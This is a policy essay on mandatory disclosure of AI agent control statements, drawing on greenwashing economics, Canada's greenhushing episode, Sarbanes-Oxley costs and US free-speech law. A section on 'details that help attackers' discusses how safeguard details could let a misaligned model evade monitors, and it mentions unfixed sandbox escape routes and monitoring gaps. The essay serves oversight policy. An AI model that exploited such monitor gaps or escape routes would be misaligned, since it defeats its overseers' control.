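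Large buyers should put the nine fields into their contracts now, because doing so would show which fields developers can complete and which tests cost too much. Standards bodies could then revise the form before a legislature made any of it compulsory. The FTC can publish its guide without waiting for either, since developers already advertise that their agents ask before acting.

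## Would such a rule make developers say less?

A rule that only punished false claims would probably make developers say less. A developer is fairly safe from the FTC if it publishes nothing about its agent's controls, but filling in nine fields would give regulators nine things to check. Economists have modelled this problem for environmental claims, and it arose in Canada in 2024.

### A model of when companies fall silent

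*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) treats greenwashing as a company publishing good news about its environmental record and withholding the bad. One example is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted an advanced wastewater system that it had installed on only 3 of its 26 ships.

In their model, a company has two activities, and each is either an environmental success or a failure. Investors know the probability of success, r. The manager has a probability θ of learning each result before reporting. The manager wants to maximize the share price and can withhold any result, but can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes. If the company reports one success and nothing else, an activist group may investigate, and it imposes a penalty if it finds that the manager hid a failure.

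The penalty affects only a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Without a penalty, that manager reports just the success. If the expected penalty is larger than anything the company could gain by hiding the failure, the manager instead reports both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ), and neither if r is above it.

Silence can pay because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a failure or hasn't learned the results. Suppose a success adds 10 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, r is 80% and the penalty is high enough to stop half-truths. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give these values:

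| Chance that the manager knows each result | Value of reporting both | Value of silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 12.7 | Silence |
| 90% | 10 | 5.7 | Report both |

At 50%, investors give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt. At 90%, they suspect that it has something to hide.

Penalties therefore silence companies with good reputations and poor information, while companies with worse reputations and better information disclose more. A well-regarded agent developer that rarely tests its controls would probably stop talking about them. The evidence Lyon and Maxwell cite mostly supports the prediction of more disclosure. For example, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports.

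### True claims and mistaken verdicts

The activist group in the model never punishes a company by mistake, but a regulator or court might. Suppose a claim is worth 10 to a developer, the fine for a false claim is 100, and the regulator audits 20% of claims. If audits always catch false claims, a false claim carries an expected loss of 20 (20% × 100), so the developer drops it. If auditors also wrongly condemn true claims in 60% of audits, a true claim carries an expected loss of 12 (20% × 60% × 100), so the developer drops it too.

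A smaller fine would help a little. With these numbers, any fine above 50 deters the false claim, and any fine below about 83 leaves the true claim worth making. Reducing auditors' mistakes would help much more. If auditors condemn only 10% of the true claims they audit, the true claim is worth making at any fine below 500.

An error rate of 60% would be far too high for a real regulator. But developers act on the error rate they fear, and they may fear a high one if the law doesn't explain what evidence is good enough. The proposed rule should therefore also require the regulator to publish the test methods it accepts before it fines anyone. A developer that used one of them and reported the result accurately could then not be accused of having inadequate evidence.

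### What happened in Canada

"Greenhushing" means keeping quiet about environmental efforts to avoid criticism or lawsuits. Canadian companies cited these risks as a reason for deleting material after Parliament passed Bill C-59 in June 2024. The law required a company that claimed environmental benefits for its business to have "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". Osler's *Further amendments to the environmental claims provisions of the Competition Act* (2026) explains that the law never defined that methodology. From June 2025, private parties could also bring cases with the Competition Tribunal's permission.

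Some companies reacted before the law took effect. The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's six largest oilsands companies, had spent millions of dollars publicizing its climate efforts. CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules* reports that the group then removed everything from its website and social media feeds. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, Pathways said the removal had nothing to do with whether it believed its statements were accurate. *Governance Insights 2026*, by the law firm Davies, reports that the group feared "frivolous litigation".

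Three surveys show how common such retreats were among the 200 or so companies in Canada's main share index: the consultancy Millani's *Perception vs. Reality* (2025), the law firm Torys' *Climate disclosure at a crossroads* (2025), and a Queen's University survey summarised in *More companies are reporting emissions even as actual reductions lag* (Bickis, 2025).

| Companies that… | Earlier | Later | Source |
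|---|---|---|---|
| published a sustainability report | 73% | 76% | Millani |
| published a sustainability, climate or similar report | 95% | 91% | Torys |
| had a public net-zero target | 45% | 39% | Torys |
| reported emissions from their own operations | 72% | 79% | Bickis |
| did so, weighted by market value | 91% | 88% | Bickis |

The number of reports rose in some surveys and fell in others, perhaps because the surveys count different documents, but none shows a general collapse. Millani found 11 mining and energy companies that cited the law as their reason for withholding or removing material. Seven of these companies had published a report within the previous two years. If those seven had kept publishing, the share of companies with a report would have been 79% instead of 76%.

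But the companies that stopped reporting emissions included large energy producers, whose emissions matter most to investors, so the share of companies reporting could rise while the share weighted by market value fell. Millani also found that some companies deleted forecasts and targets but kept publishing reports, so the main harm may have been less detailed disclosure.

It is hard to know how much of this was bad. If Pathways could not support its claims, the law was meant to get them removed. By April 2026 neither the regulator nor anyone else had taken a case about environmental claims to the Tribunal, so the claims have not been tested under the new provisions. The law was also not the only cause of the retreat. *The ESG and DEI backlash has caught up to corporate Canada* (McIntyre, 2026) connects it to a wider reaction against environmental and diversity policies that began in the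 United States. A researcher whose work informed the law argues in *Corporate Knights* magazine that greenhushing is not the problem companies say it is, and that Amazon, Walmart and others weakened their climate promises too.

The government still chose to weaken the provisions. In its November 2025 budget, it said they had "created investment uncertainty", as the law firm Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Budget 2025* reports. In March 2026 Parliament removed the methodology requirement and barred private parties from bringing cases under the provision on business claims, though they can still seek permission to challenge claims about products. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the law, says companies must still have adequate and proper substantiation for their claims.

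Canada kept the duty to hold evidence and dropped the standard that nobody could define. A rule for agents should start there. It could leave enforcement to regulators for the first two years while developers learn what each field requires. The retreat from targets is also a reason to keep the proposed safe harbor for honest plans.

None of this would stop a developer from disclosing nothing. Queen's University's Smith School of Business says that under Canada's voluntary system, the companies that share their efforts are usually those with strong stories to tell. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank that criticises the law's chilling effect, notes that the EU makes climate disclosure mandatory. For agents, the best argument for requiring disclosure as well as imposing penalties is that developers could otherwise stay silent. The proposed rule therefore requires a statement for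 four kinds of action, even from developers that advertise no control.

### Reasons not to look

Mandatory disclosure creates a different temptation, which is to avoid finding anything that would have to be reported. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* about AI models that developers use for their own research and engineering. The same incentive appears in Lyon and Maxwell's model, where a manager with bad news would prefer the company to have no system for measuring its environmental impact, because investors would then more readily believe that the manager didn't know. Lyon and Maxwell cite earlier research which found that many American companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

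Charnock and colleagues reply that outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which may make developers more willing to be open with them. Confidential reviews can uncover weaknesses, but they don't help a buyer who wants to know the failure rate. The rule should therefore let developers share the results of open-ended attacks on their own controls only with a reviewer, but require them to run a standard set of tests and publish the results. A developer that hadn't run the standard tests would have to write "not tested", so buyers could see that it didn't know how often its controls failed.

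If a confidential exercise showed that a published claim was false, the developer would still have to correct the claim. Some developers might skip the open-ended attacks for that reason, and a disclosure rule can't easily prevent this.

### Details that help attackers

A description of a control can help someone defeat it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations, such as monitors and classifiers. Describing the training methods generally doesn't reveal specific weaknesses, but the details of a safeguard can expose its gaps to hackers and to a misaligned model that could exploit them to evade it.

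They recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels of the kind auditors already use. Four disclosures seem to them especially valuable for their low risk:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
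- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

The control statement needs a similar division, with a confidential annex for reviewers.

| Public statement | Confidential annex |
|---|---|
| A model checks web pages but not emails | The features that make it flag a page |
| It missed 70 of 1,000 test attacks | The 70 attacks |
| Staff respond to alerts within an hour | The activity that triggers an alert |
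| The sandbox has an unfixed escape route | How to use the route |

Attackers would still learn something useful from the public entries, most obviously that nothing checks emails. But customers need to know that to decide whether to let the agent read their inbox. Customers have no setting to change for monitoring inside a laboratory, so the developer could publish the share of agent activity it monitors and give reviewers the list of what it leaves out. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a reviewer with such a list would have seen that OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover its hacking tests.

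An annex is useful only if someone competent reads and can check it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders struggle to confirm a report without access to the models and systems behind it. They point to a 2026 METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. So the largest developers can share secrets with a reviewer when they want to. Smaller developers may find it harder to interest a reviewer.

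### Candid developers as easy targets

A developer that admits its failures may be the first to face a lawsuit. Lyon and Maxwell describe how activists denounced the oil company BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, while giving less attention to Exxon, which had loudly doubted climate change. At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwashing. Similarly, a lawyer for a customer who lost money could cite a developer's published 2% failure rate to argue that the developer knew its agent was unsafe. A rival that had never measured its failure rate would be harder to accuse of that. California can already use OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident against the company.

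Candour does protect a developer against some claims. The activists complained that BP promoted renewable energy without mentioning its oil exploration, whereas a complete control statement includes the bad news. A customer who has read about the 2% can hardly say the developer hid it. But the customer could still sue for negligence, and the developer's knowledge might then count against it.

American law partly protects people who fix a hazard after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use the fix to prove earlier negligence. A legislature could give the same protection to developers who promptly correct a control statement. Regulators could also choose developers to audit at random, so that admitting a gap wouldn't make an audit more likely. Mandatory disclosure would help too, because a developer that published its failure rate would no longer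 stand out.

### The cost for small developers

Charnock and colleagues did not analyse what their proposed reports would cost. They expect most of the expense to come at the start and later reports to be cheaper for developers that already publish system cards. A start-up with five employees probably has no system card to work from.

Such costs can fall more heavily on small companies, as they did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act required American listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have auditors check the assessment. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest companies to comply paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for the largest. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check, but they still had to assess their controls.

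The agent rule should make the same compromise. A small developer would complete all nine fields, but it could run fewer tests and state that nobody outside the company had checked the results. If it built its agent on a larger company's platform, it could copy many of the entries from the platform's statement. Small developers should not be completely exempt, because their agents can empty a customer's account just as a large company's can. The stricter duties should depend on what the agent can do and how many people use it, as well as on the developer's revenue.

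### Statements that few customers read

Most customers will never open a control statement. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 looked at the licence agreement. Developers could make the statements even less worth reading by filling the field for known gaps with boilerplate warnings.

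However, a disclosure can work even if few customers read it. Few members of Mercer's pension fund probably studied its investments, but a single campaign group exposed the coal holdings. Journalists, purchasing departments and competitors could use control statements in the same way.

Customers who read only the sales page depend on the rule's requirements for its wording, so developers should have to test that wording on buyers. For instance, a developer could show its sales page to 100 shopkeepers and ask whether the agent can buy something without approval during a scheduled task. If 60 gave the wrong answer, the developer would have to rewrite the page, even if the full statement was accurate.

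### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The leading case on advertising is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Governments can demand "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about an advertised service if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

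Later rulings show limits on what the law can make organisations say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of another California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the court thought this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

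Most of the nine fields are much closer to the Ohio lawyer's court costs because they cover plain facts, such as whether payment approval is on by default and how many test purchases went wrong. The field for known gaps is more vulnerable because it covers "serious" risks that nobody has tested, and developers can honestly disagree about which risks are serious. A fixed list of risks, each marked "tested" or "not tested", would avoid that judgment.

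Developers could also challenge the duty to publish a statement for an agent whose safety they have never advertised, since the Ohio lawyer had made a claim that needed correcting and they would not have. But in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that a government can require factual labels for reasons other than correcting a claim, in that case to tell shoppers which country their meat came from.

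The wording rules raise a separate difficulty because they restrict what developers may say. The government can ban misleading advertising, but a developer could argue that "blocks" is an accurate word for a reviewing model that does block most attacks. A regulator would need good evidence that buyers take "blocks" to mean "always blocks" before reserving the word for code-enforced controls. The free-speech objection is a reason to narrow some of the fields and survey buyers first, but not to give up on mandatory disclosure. Private buyers who put the nine fields into their contracts avoid this problem because the First Amendment restricts only the government.
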